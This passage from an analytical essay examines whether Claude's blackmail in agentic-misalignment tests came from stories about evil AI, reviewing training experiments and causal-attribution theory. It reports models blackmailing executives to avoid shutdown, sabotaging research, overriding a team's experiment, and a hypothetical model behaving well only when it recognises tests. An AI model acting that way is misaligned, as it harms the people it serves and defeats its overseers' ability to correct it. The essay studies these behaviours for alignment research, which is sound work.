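These statements differ in content as well as confidence. A pretrained model's training data includes crime novels, court reports and office gossip, and the model could have learned about blackmail from any of them. Science fiction is a much narrower source than all of that data. The text Anthropic described on X may include essays and forum posts about dangerous AI, but it excludes thrillers about human blackmailers.

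Much of the press repeated the narrow claim and made it sound firmer. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) did quote the words "most likely" below its headline. TechCrunch's headline, which Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts* brought to more readers, had no such qualification. The Next Web wrote that Anthropic had "traced" the behaviour to science fiction, which suggests that someone had identified particular texts as the source, though it also questioned whether the explanation was complete. Futurism's *Blame Game* accused the company of blaming the internet at large.

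The claim was still circulating in November, when Finn (2026) wrote in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* that Anthropic had reported that Claude treats an unfamiliar test as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on what it read in pretraining. But Kutasov and colleagues had proposed this as part of a hypothesis.

### The evidence for a gap in post-training

Kutasov and colleagues started from three possible explanations:

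- The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless was accidentally encouraging blackmail.
- Claude was generalising badly from other parts of its training, such as training for skills.
- Safety training had gaps, and in situations it didn't cover, Claude fell back on its pretraining prior.

Anthropic's researchers now think gaps in alignment training were largely responsible for the blackmail. Nearly all of the Claude 4 models' alignment training consisted of chat conversations in which the model used no tools. In the blackmail scenario, the model works alone and sends emails.

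The table lists the main evidence. "Honeypots" are staged scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, here by committing blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

| What the researchers did | What they found | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ran a scaled-down version of post-training, focused on alignment data, on a small Claude model | Misalignment fell slightly, then levelled off | Insertion, but of post-training data |
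| Changed the AI's name in a research sabotage test | Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more under names other than Claude | Observation |
| Trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about good AI | Misalignment on the honeypots fell significantly | Insertion |
| Trained on documents about Claude's constitution, along with stories | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% | Insertion |
| Continued with reinforcement learning after such training | The better-behaved models kept their lead | Insertion, followed through a later stage |

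None of these experiments removes the suspected stories or adds more of them, and none scores pretraining documents for their influence on blackmail.

The scaled-down run tests whether alignment training caused the blackmail. If that training had rewarded blackmail, more training should have raised the rate, but the rate fell a little. In the later reinforcement learning experiment, one of the four starting models had received only ordinary chat and agent data, with no special documents, and it also improved as it trained on harmlessness tasks. Together these results are fairly good evidence against the first explanation.

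They are much weaker evidence against the second. Both experiments focused on alignment or harmlessness, but a model might learn to push obstacles aside when it is trained on tasks that reward it for getting a job done. Dixit found that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on harmless records of agents at work made it leak confidential information more often, though it still hardly ever blackmailed anyone. Anthropic's statement that post-training wasn't making blackmail worse is therefore broader than what these runs tested.

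A mistake peculiar to Anthropic's training can't explain why Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed as often as Claude Opus 4. At least one cause was probably something the models shared. But the developers all train on web text and use similar post-training methods, and all the models faced the same scenario, so the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered.

It is also unclear how much of the 65% starting rate came from pretraining. Before testing their experimental models for blackmail, Kutasov and colleagues used a small set of transcripts from a production reinforcement learning run to teach them to chat. Such transcripts can pass on a trait without displaying it, as happened when Gemini 3 Flash learned to blackmail from another model's role-play responses. The transcripts might therefore explain part of the starting rate. They can't easily explain why adding documents helped, because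 in a series of runs that varied only the documents, every model learned from the same transcripts and blackmail still fell from over 60% to 25% as the documents grew to more than 300 million tokens.

The experiment with names also supports the idea of a gap. Kutasov and colleagues chose the other names at random, and Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more under them, though it often misbehaved as Claude too. They suggest that safety training had shaped the Claude character specifically, so it had less effect when the model played another AI. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain where the misbehaviour came from in the first place. IFLScience reported that a pseudonym made the chatbot a bit more likely to attempt blackmail, but the comparison Kutasov and colleagues published measured research sabotage.

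Of the three explanations, a gap in post-training has the best support overall. Chat training without tools left Claude poorly prepared to act on its own, and new documents improved its behaviour. There is far less evidence that the blackmail came from stories about evil AI in particular, rather than from pretraining in general.

### Inferring a cause from a remedy

In the first experiment, Kutasov and colleagues gave a base model Anthropic's constitution for Claude (a document about how Claude should think and behave) and asked it to write stories about superintelligent AI that lives up to the constitution. They trained a model on these stories and then on ordinary chats, and compared it with a model trained only on the chats. The stories were not about blackmail or the other honeypots.

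In later experiments, the researchers added about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to their documents about the constitution. Many of these stories show an AI setting healthy boundaries, handling self-criticism or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Adding them cut blackmail and other honeypot failures by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

Even if stories about good AI reduce blackmail, it doesn't follow that stories about evil AI caused it. As with the aligned documents of Tice and colleagues, a remedy can work whatever the cause was. Suppose Claude had learned to blackmail entirely from stories about evil AI, or entirely from thrillers about people. If the new documents suppress 71% of blackmail in either case, the rate falls from 65% to 19% in both.

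In the notation for insertion and removal effects, with G for the good documents and E for the text about evil AI,

- the experiments measure T(D) − T(D + G)
- a claim that the trait depends on E concerns T(D) − T(D − E + R)

The first number can be large while the second is zero if another source is enough to sustain blackmail without E, but G still suppresses the blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues' results with other remedies show that a remedy's success is weak evidence about the cause. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the honeypots and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses that resisted the temptation. Average misalignment fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the responses also explained the model's values and ethics, and to about 1% with a larger version of that dataset, which had about 85 million tokens.

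They then matched that result with only 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The AI in these conversations never has to decide whether to save itself. If a remedy revealed the cause, this result would imply that Claude had blackmailed people because it had read too much bad advice. The conversations also seem to have worked better than the stories, so it would be odd to treat only the stories as a clue to where the blackmail came from.

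The quality of the responses also mattered a great deal. In the final step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, misalignment was 19%, barely below where it started. Text on the right subject was therefore not enough, at least for this remedy.

Newer models' excellent scores are no better as evidence of where the blackmail came from. Kutasov and colleagues report that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail entirely on this evaluation. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, and it changed many other parts of its training around the same time. The Next Web credited the improvement to a dataset of stories in which AIs face similar predicaments and choose well, but it conflated the stories with the training on honeypots.

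### The best case for Anthropic's belief

Soon after the announcement, Lermen (2026) objected in *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* that the research hardly tested the claim. "Hyperstition" here is the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps bring it into existence. Lermen thought models probably pick up some bad behaviour by imitating characters from pretraining, but saw no good reason to single out AI characters.

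Lermen proposed two other explanations that fit the same results. Claude may have read many stories of people blackmailing people and cast itself as the disgruntled employee. The scenario encourages this, because the affair has no purpose in the plot unless somebody uses it. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may have given Claude a weak drive for power, and Claude may have known enough about the world to recognize that blackmail would work. In either case, training on many stories about good AI could have overwhelmed the tendency to blackmail.

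A commenter replied that why Claude blackmailed and how to stop it are separate questions, and that the best fix doesn't have to reverse the cause. On this view, the stories are useful evidence because they show that training on documents can change the rate of blackmail even after ordinary post-training. Pretraining is also training on documents, so this makes it more plausible that something in the pretraining data affected blackmail too.

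Other evidence also supports the hypothesis that these stories were the source. More documents had a larger effect, and the effect persisted through reinforcement learning. The model behaved worse when it wasn't playing Claude, and alignment training didn't seem to be the cause. Fiction also contains many machines that turn on the people who try to switch them off. None of these facts alone would persuade a sceptic, but several indirect signs can together make a hypothesis probable, and people in many fields reasonably rely on such arguments. Anthropic also said that it believed the stories were the source, which needs less support than a claim to have proved it.

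This is a good defence of the view that blackmail came from pretraining. It is a weaker defence of the narrower claim that blackmail came from text about evil AI, because most of the evidence doesn't favour that text over other pretraining text. A calculation with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose someone starts by giving equal probability to three explanations: post-training, text about evil AI, and other pretraining text, and that the combined evidence is ten times as likely under either pretraining explanation as under post-training.

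| Explanation | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | 33% | 5% |
| Text about evil AI | 33% | 48% |
| Other pretraining text | 33% | 48% |

Confidence that the source lies somewhere in pretraining rises from 67% to 95%. But text about evil AI remains as likely to be the source as other pretraining text, so more evidence of the same kind could never raise its probability above 50%. The calculation also assumes a single source, although several could have contributed.

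Somebody who starts with higher odds that text about evil AI caused the blackmail will end with higher odds, and there is a decent argument for starting higher. A machine that learns of its own shutdown is familiar in science fiction and has no exact counterpart in stories about people. But blackmail is ordinary human behaviour, and secrets and dismissals are common in fiction about offices.

The models' own explanations don't sound much like those of evil machines either. In Kutasov and colleagues' example of typical reasoning before blackmail, the model writes that its assigned goal is to serve American interests and that decommissioning would end its ability to do so. It calls blackmail an ethical grey area and goes ahead because the stakes are high. This reads more like an official making excuses, though written reasoning may not reveal what really drives a model.

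### Evidence since May 2026

Anthropic has not published a training run that left out the suspected stories, or an analysis that attributes blackmail to them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a later study by its researchers, looked for new kinds of failure in newer models and cited the work on Claude's training as progress against blackmail. In one scenario, an AI research agent objects to an experiment that its team has decided to run. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time. The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so the rate is only a rough guide. The result suggests that training away blackmail leaves some readiness to override people, but it does not show where either tendency began.

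*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review, questions whether the original tests measured self-preservation. It notes that models sometimes argued that they were valuable to the organisation, rather than that they wanted to survive. A harmful act was also the only way to preserve their goal, so they may simply have been solving the problem they were given. If that is right, text about AIs that want to live is a less obvious source of the blackmail, and the skills training that Anthropic's published runs left largely untested becomes a stronger candidate.

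The most relevant new experiments are in *Story Imprinting* (2026), which tests whether an AI assistant picks up traits from stories that contain only human characters. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the helper is insulted and then gives subtly harmful advice while remaining friendly. The trained assistant did the same in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. When GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories without sabotage, it gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time.

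Traits also carried over when the characters never stated them. In another experiment, the narrator described a helper's body language, which suggested either pleasure or reluctance whenever spreadsheets came up. The assistant, this time Kimi K2.6, later chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 66% of the time after stories suggesting pleasure, 43% after neutral stories, and 16% after stories suggesting reluctance.

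The researchers then asked which characters have the most influence. They trained Kimi on stories about helpful characters with one odd habit and dismissive characters with another, and swapped the habits in a second dataset to control for differences between them. The assistant adopted the helpful characters' habit in about half of its test conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about a tenth. In preliminary experiments, habits did not transfer significantly more strongly from AI characters than from human ones.

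This makes Lermen's disgruntled employee a more plausible influence. If acting like Claude matters more than being a machine, Claude might learn more from a polite human secretary who betrays an employer than from a robot that says it hates mankind. HAL 9000 could influence Claude for the same reason, since he is polite and helpful until the crew decides to disconnect him. The passages that Grosse and colleagues linked to a model's refusal to be shut down also fit this explanation, because they included both HAL's plea and a man close to death in a desert.

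These are still insertion tests, with a concentrated dose of synthetic stories added after pretraining. The transfer was substantially weaker when the researchers trained a base model on a mixture closer to pretraining data. Ordinary fiction may therefore have much less influence on an assistant, whether its villains are people or machines. Vetter and colleagues found that their web pages about villains caused no clear misalignment and had much the same effect as randomly chosen pages.

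OpenAI's experiment is the closest published test of the suspected kind of text. Training on documents about misbehaving AI did not make its model more likely to blackmail, which counts somewhat against the specific claim about evil AI. But that model had already been trained on ordinary web text about AI. Tice and colleagues trained a model with almost all such text filtered out, and it made fewer misaligned choices. However, their model was far smaller than Claude and answered multiple-choice questions rather than writing to an executive.

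## Why passing both tests does not identify the source

Suppose the evidence about Claude were much better than it is. Adding stories about evil AI to a corpus makes a model blackmail people more often, removing such stories makes it do so less often, and other teams get the same results. Many people would then consider it settled that Claude learned blackmail from these stories. But each of the following could still be true:

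1. The text that researchers added differs from the text they removed, and the two share only a description.
2. The removed text contains the real cause along with material that played no part.
3. Adding and removing text change the same score by different routes.
4. Claude came out of one training run, and the tests describe other runs.

If any one of these possibilities holds, the disposition could have another source. The most thorough published experiment on pretraining, by Tice and colleagues, does not rule out any of them.

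### Different text, mixed text and different routes

In pretraining, Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion synthetic tokens in one run and removed about 46.5 billion tokens of web text in another. No document belongs to both sets. Combining the two results requires assuming that the synthetic documents affect a model in the same way as the web pages because both are about misbehaving AI. But other descriptions also fit the documents. One in which an AI lies to avoid replacement is also about a worker facing dismissal and about deception that succeeds. Two positive results support these descriptions about as well as they support the one that mentions AI.

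This problem disappears when researchers put back exactly the text they removed, but that text may still be a mixture. Technical keywords such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" triggered the filter most often. The word "transformer", the name of the design behind most language models, was enough to remove a document. The filter ignored capitalization and context, so it presumably removed pages about electrical transformers as well. If one billion tokens had caused the whole effect, the result would have looked the same, even though nearly 98% of the removed text had no part in it.

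The rest of the mixture may also affect the trait. If stories raised it by 20 points and safety essays lowered it by 6, their combined effect would equal the 14-point removal effect that Tice and colleagues found on the matched questions.

The two tests can also change a model's behaviour through different mechanisms. Added documents might teach a model to expect bad behaviour from an AI, while removing web pages might leave it knowing too little to see what the bad option would gain. The results are weak evidence for this. Removing the web text had a slightly larger effect on unmatched questions than on matched ones, while adding misaligned documents throughout training affected only matched ones. If the removal had weakened the same habit that the added documents strengthened, the two patterns would probably have been more similar.

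The hint is weak, because documents added at the very end raised both rates by almost 30 points. Comparing the models question by question would be a better check. If removal changes the answers to one group of questions and addition changes the answers to another, the routes probably differ.

### One run among many

Every finished model comes from one run, with one random seed and one order of documents. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) point out that most data attribution methods describe the "average model" expected from a dataset and often don't account for how a specific model developed. The same is true of insertion and removal tests, at least when researchers do enough runs to take an average.

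Suppose a developer trains 100 models on a full corpus, and 80 of them learn to blackmail. Without the stories, only 40 out of 100 do, so the stories clearly matter. But the bounds on the probability of necessity imply that only 40 to 60 of the 80 models would not have learned to blackmail without the stories. The others would have learned it anyway, and nobody can tell from a model's blackmail rate which group it belongs to.

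Under the independence assumption that Tian and Wu considered, the number would be 48 of the 80 models. But Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, point out that this kind of assumption can fail when a hidden factor affects both the outcome with the cause and the outcome without it. A random seed could easily be such a factor, since a seed that makes a model quick to learn blackmail from one source may also make it quick to learn it from another.

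### Dependence and production

Even a complete record of one run would leave open what "source" means. A statement about where Claude's blackmail came from concerns one particular case. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, calls causation in a particular case actual causality and notes that a good definition of it has proved very hard to find.

Hall argues in *Two Concepts of Causation* that the word "cause" covers two relations. One event depends on a second if it would not have happened without the second. One event produces another if it helps to bring it about through a continuous chain of events. The two relations usually occur together, but either can occur without the other.

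Production without dependence occurs in preemption, where one cause produces the effect before a backup cause can. The candle produced the fire, but the loss of the house did not depend on it, because the faulty heater would have destroyed the house anyway.

In Hall's example of dependence without production, Suzy pilots a bomber in a war and Billy pilots her escort. Hundreds of miles from her, Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot her down. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but no chain of physical events leads from the shot to the bombing. Hall calls this double prevention, because Billy prevented something that would have prevented the bombing.

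Double prevention could easily happen in training. Suppose a model learns to blackmail from crime novels, and the developer's safety training would normally suppress the habit. The corpus also contains articles about how companies test AI systems. The model learns from these articles to recognise safety examples as tests, so it behaves well only when a situation looks like a test. Adding the articles raises the rate of blackmail in other situations, and removing them lowers it. The articles therefore pass the tests for both sufficiency and necessity, even if they never mention blackmail and the model learned the habit entirely from the novels.

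The clearest reason why passing both tests doesn't identify a source is that both measure dependence, whereas someone who asks where a habit came from usually wants to know what produced it.

Production may look easier to establish for a language model than for a fire, since a developer can record every step of training. Let θₖ be the model's parameters after k updates, and let f measure the trait. Over K updates, the total change in the trait is exactly

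f(θ_K) − f(θ₀) = Σ [f(θₖ₊₁) − f(θₖ)]

Each term on the right is the change during one update, and each update uses a known batch of text. Pretraining in the experiment by Tice and colleagues took about 119,000 updates of 4.2 million tokens each. With enough computing power, one could measure f after each update and attribute the change to that update's batch.

But this sum credits text only if it changed the measure when the model was trained on it. A document that taught the model what a threat is might not have changed the rate of blackmail, even though later documents could not have taught blackmail without it. The sum would then give all the credit to the later documents. Hall holds that production is transitive, so a cause of a cause is itself a cause. On that view, the earlier document deserves some credit too.

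### A preempted source in training

In a simplified case, a model's training data contains two possible sources of blackmail. In pretraining, the model learns to blackmail from stories about AI. In fine-tuning, it learns to imitate the responses of an older model that also blackmailed people. Those responses would have taught it to blackmail, but they add nothing because it already does.

| Training data | Does the finished model blackmail? | What installs the habit |
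|---|---|---|
| Stories and responses | Yes | Stories |
| Stories only | Yes | Stories |
| Responses only | Yes | Responses |
| Neither | No | – |

Removing either the stories or the responses from the full corpus has no effect, and adding either one to a corpus without the other produces the habit. Ordinary overdetermination, where both sources contribute at once, gives the same results. A researcher could train all four models, measure each one perfectly, and still not know that the stories produced the habit in the model trained on the full corpus. The last column comes from watching the habit appear during training.

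Philosophers have tried to extend the idea of dependence to such cases. One approach is to look for a chain of events in which each depends on the one before it. That fails here because the responses would install the habit again if someone erased it at the end of pretraining, so the final habit doesn't depend on the intermediate one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about preemption also led David Lewis, who developed the best-known theory of this kind, to revise it fairly radically.

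Halpern and Judea Pearl's approach handles the case by holding some facts fixed. In the 2015 version, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred and changing the event would have changed the outcome while certain other facts stayed as they actually were. The cause must also contain no superfluous parts.

To apply this, let E and L record whether the corpus contains the early stories and the later responses. Let I_E and I_L record whether each one installs the habit, and let B record whether the finished model blackmails. All five are 1 for yes and 0 for no. The relations between them are:

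- I_E = E
- I_L = 1 if L = 1 and I_E = 0, and otherwise 0
- B = 1 if I_E = 1 or I_L = 1, and otherwise 0

In the actual run, E, L, I_E and B are all 1, and I_L is 0 because the responses installed nothing. If we hold I_L at 0 and remove the stories, I_E becomes 0 and so does B, which makes the stories an actual cause. Removing the responses does not change B, whichever facts we hold fixed, because the stories still install the habit. The responses are therefore not a cause.

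This matches the intuitive verdict, but only because the model includes I_E and I_L. If the model had only E, L and B, the two sources would look alike, and Halpern's definition would count each as only part of a joint cause. Halpern regards this sensitivity to the choice of variables as a virtue, since someone who cares how an outcome came about should include the mechanism. He also concedes that he knows no convincing way to prove that any definition is the right one. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already concluded that equations of this kind don't settle every case without added assumptions about what is normal. What counts as an "actual source" therefore depends partly on how someone chooses to describe the training run.

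It's also unclear how to do this calculation on a real model. Holding I_L at 0 would mean training without the stories and somehow preventing the responses from installing blackmail while they still taught everything else. Zhang and colleagues note that theories of actual causation have mostly dealt with small problems, such as two people throwing rocks, and are hard to apply to the training of large models. Their own method estimates how the finished model would differ if the updates from one training stage were removed and the later stages ran as usual. This method measures dependence, so in the preemption case the exact effect of the stage with the stories would be zero.

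Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) offer a compromise in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, and illustrate the problem with a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. Changing only her score would not have helped her, and neither would changing only her gender, because the bank would then have seen her score. But if we hold fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check, she would have got the loan as a man, so her gender was the cause. The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are calculated without holding that fact fixed, and they give her credit score responsibility comparable to that of her gender.

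An exact search for the right facts to hold fixed quickly becomes infeasible as the number of variables grows. Urbaniak and colleagues instead sample many possible sets of facts and average the results, which gives each candidate a graded score. Their method works on large models, but it needs a causal model from which to sample what would have happened. To apply it to language model training, researchers would first have to specify variables like I_E and I_L and learn how they interact, which is most of the original problem.

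### Traits with no single source

All these accounts are based on the assumption that a trait has only a few candidate sources. This may not hold for a trait that thousands of documents each support a little.

Suppose one side wins an election by 17 votes to 2. Switching any single vote would not have changed the result. By Halpern's 2015 definition, each winning vote is only part of a cause. Any eight of them together are a cause, because switching eight would reverse the result and switching seven would not.

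One can still assign each voter a degree of responsibility. Urbaniak and colleagues describe a measure by Chockler and Halpern that sets a factor's responsibility at 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other factors that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. In the election, seven other voters must switch before one vote becomes decisive, so each of the 17 has a responsibility of 1/8.

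Suppose a model acquires a habit once it has read at least 600 documents of some kind, and the corpus contains 1,000. After 400 are removed, removing one more would end the habit, so each document's responsibility is 1/401. If the developer adds another 1,000 such documents, each document's responsibility drops to 1/1,401, although the original documents and the habit are the same. A Shapley division of the habit over the original corpus would give each document 1/1,000. The shares depend on the corpus and the formula, and none of them identifies a document as the source.

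This is a good reason to say that a diffuse trait has contributing shares but no source. Calling something the source implies that it differs from the rest of the corpus, but here every document of the relevant kind is in the same position. Philosophers recognise contributing causes as a separate category, which Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, distinguishes from both total and actual causes. Kistler also finds that no existing account fully reduces causation to anything simpler.

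Calling the thousand documents the source as a group is useful if they have something in common besides their effect on the model, for instance if they all come from one archive of fan fiction. If they are scattered across court reports, novels, forums and management advice, and share only that effect, it adds little to saying that the habit came from the corpus.

Some traits do have a clear source. When Rosser and Lee mixed risky financial advice with harmless conversations, the advice was plainly the source of the misalignment, even though no single example mattered much. Experiments could show whether blackmail is more like that case or more like an election.

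### Whether developers need to know

A developer may care mainly about which change to the data works, and insertion and removal tests measure that. Tice and colleagues, for example, recommend adding documents about well-behaved AI. In their experiments, also filtering the corpus gave only small further gains, which they consider too little to justify the effort and the loss of useful data. Their advice doesn't depend on where the misaligned choices came from.

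This reply is mostly right for choosing the next corpus. Preemption complicates it only a little, because a developer can remove the stories and the responses together as well as one at a time, which takes more experiments but doesn't require a theory of actual causation.

Double prevention is a more serious problem. When a developer removes the articles about testing, blackmail falls, but the model still has what it learned from crime novels, and only the safety training keeps that in check. If later training on other tasks weakens this restraint, the blackmail could return. The developer may believe the habit is gone, but would keep testing for it if they knew it came from crime novels.

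The reply also doesn't help anyone who has to explain an incident, since a remedy can work whatever the source was.

### Experiments that would narrow the answer

Several experiments would rule out particular rival explanations, though none would solve the problem entirely. Most would build on the filtered and unfiltered models that Tice and colleagues have already trained.

A restoration test on the filtered corpus should use separate runs to return three kinds of removed text: neutral explanations of AI, stories and warnings about it, and pages that the filter caught by accident. Each kind would go back in its natural quantity, spread through the corpus as before. If only one kind brought the trait back, the others could not have been the cause by themselves. Because the test uses natural documents in realistic quantities, the result also couldn't come from synthetic text being unusually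 potent. Researchers should also run tests that restore all but one kind, in case several kinds are each enough to bring the trait back.

Graded removal means taking out a quarter of the suspected text, then half, then three quarters. If the rate falls in proportion, each portion contributes equally. If it stays level and then drops suddenly, the text is redundant, as in the election. Repeating the removal with different random selections of documents would also test whether a few unusually potent documents are responsible, since the results would then vary a lot depending on whether those documents stayed in.

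A two-by-two design tests every combination of filtering or not filtering and adding or not adding documents. Tice and colleagues tested all four combinations with aligned documents and three of the four with misaligned documents. The table gives the rates of misaligned choices on matched questions for models that received the documents throughout training.

| | Nothing added | Aligned documents added | Misaligned documents added |
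|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered corpus | 45% | 9% | 51% |
| Filtered corpus | 31% | 4% | No result |

One caption in the paper mentions a filtered model with misaligned documents, but none of the results tables include it. That model's cell is the most informative of the six about where misaligned choices come from. If the misaligned documents can substitute for the removed web text, the model should score about 51%, like its unfiltered counterpart. If the effects of filtering and of the documents add up, it should score about 37%. If the documents affect only a model that already knows a lot about AI, it should stay near 31%.

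These outcomes are close together, and the highest is also what random guessing would give. The version that adds documents in an extra billion tokens at the end would separate them better. Its unfiltered model scored 74%, so the same three possibilities would give scores of roughly 74%, 60% and 31%. That version also takes much less compute, since the filtered model already exists and needs only the last step. A score near 74% would rule out that misaligned documents need the removed web text to have an effect, but it would not show that the web text worked in the same way.

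Researchers could separate what a text is about from how it portrays AI by rewriting the removed pages in which an AI behaves badly so that it behaves acceptably, while keeping the facts, length and style. A model trained on the rewritten pages would know as much about AI as one trained on the originals, so a lack of knowledge could not explain a lower rate. Because rewriting may have effects of its own, a control model should be trained on pages that the same rewriter has paraphrased without changing the AI's behaviour.

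Repeating each version of the training with several seeds and data orders would rule out chance. Suppose the rate varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, so the 6-point effect of the misaligned documents could easily be due to chance, while the 14-point effect of filtering probably isn't. With five runs of each version, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to 1.9 points, and a 6-point effect would be unlikely to arise by chance. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that training is surprisingly stable across seeds, but the rate of one particular trait may be less stable. They put the cost of a complete run at about $35,000, so a two-by-two design with five runs per cell would cost about $700,000.

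The best way to detect preemption is to track the trait across checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. If a model already blackmails before fine-tuning, the fine-tuning responses did not install the habit. Researchers could then fine-tune that checkpoint on responses from a better-behaved model instead, and see whether the habit lasts. They could also use the original responses to fine-tune a model that was never trained on the stories. If that model learns to blackmail, the responses were a backup that the stories preempted.

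Tice and colleagues tested their models every 2,000 updates during midtraining, or about every 8.4 billion tokens. Most of the models came close to their final rate of misaligned choices early in that stage, so later documents changed little. Those documents might have changed a lot in a model that had not already been trained on similar ones. The models were also first trained on large numbers of multiple-choice questions early in midtraining, so some of the change may reflect the multiple-choice format.

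Researchers could use attribution to choose the text for a removal and restoration test. They would score the documents for their effect on blackmail, remove the highest-scoring ones and train again. In separate control runs, they would remove the same number of random documents, or the same number of low-scoring documents on the same subjects. If only the first removal lowered the rate of blackmail, neither the amount of text nor its subject could explain the result. Researchers would then return only the high-scoring documents to their original places in the stripped corpus and train again, to test whether they are enough to restore the habit in that corpus. If they are, and if blackmail rose across checkpoints of the original run as the model was trained on these documents, there would be a strong case that the documents produced the habit.
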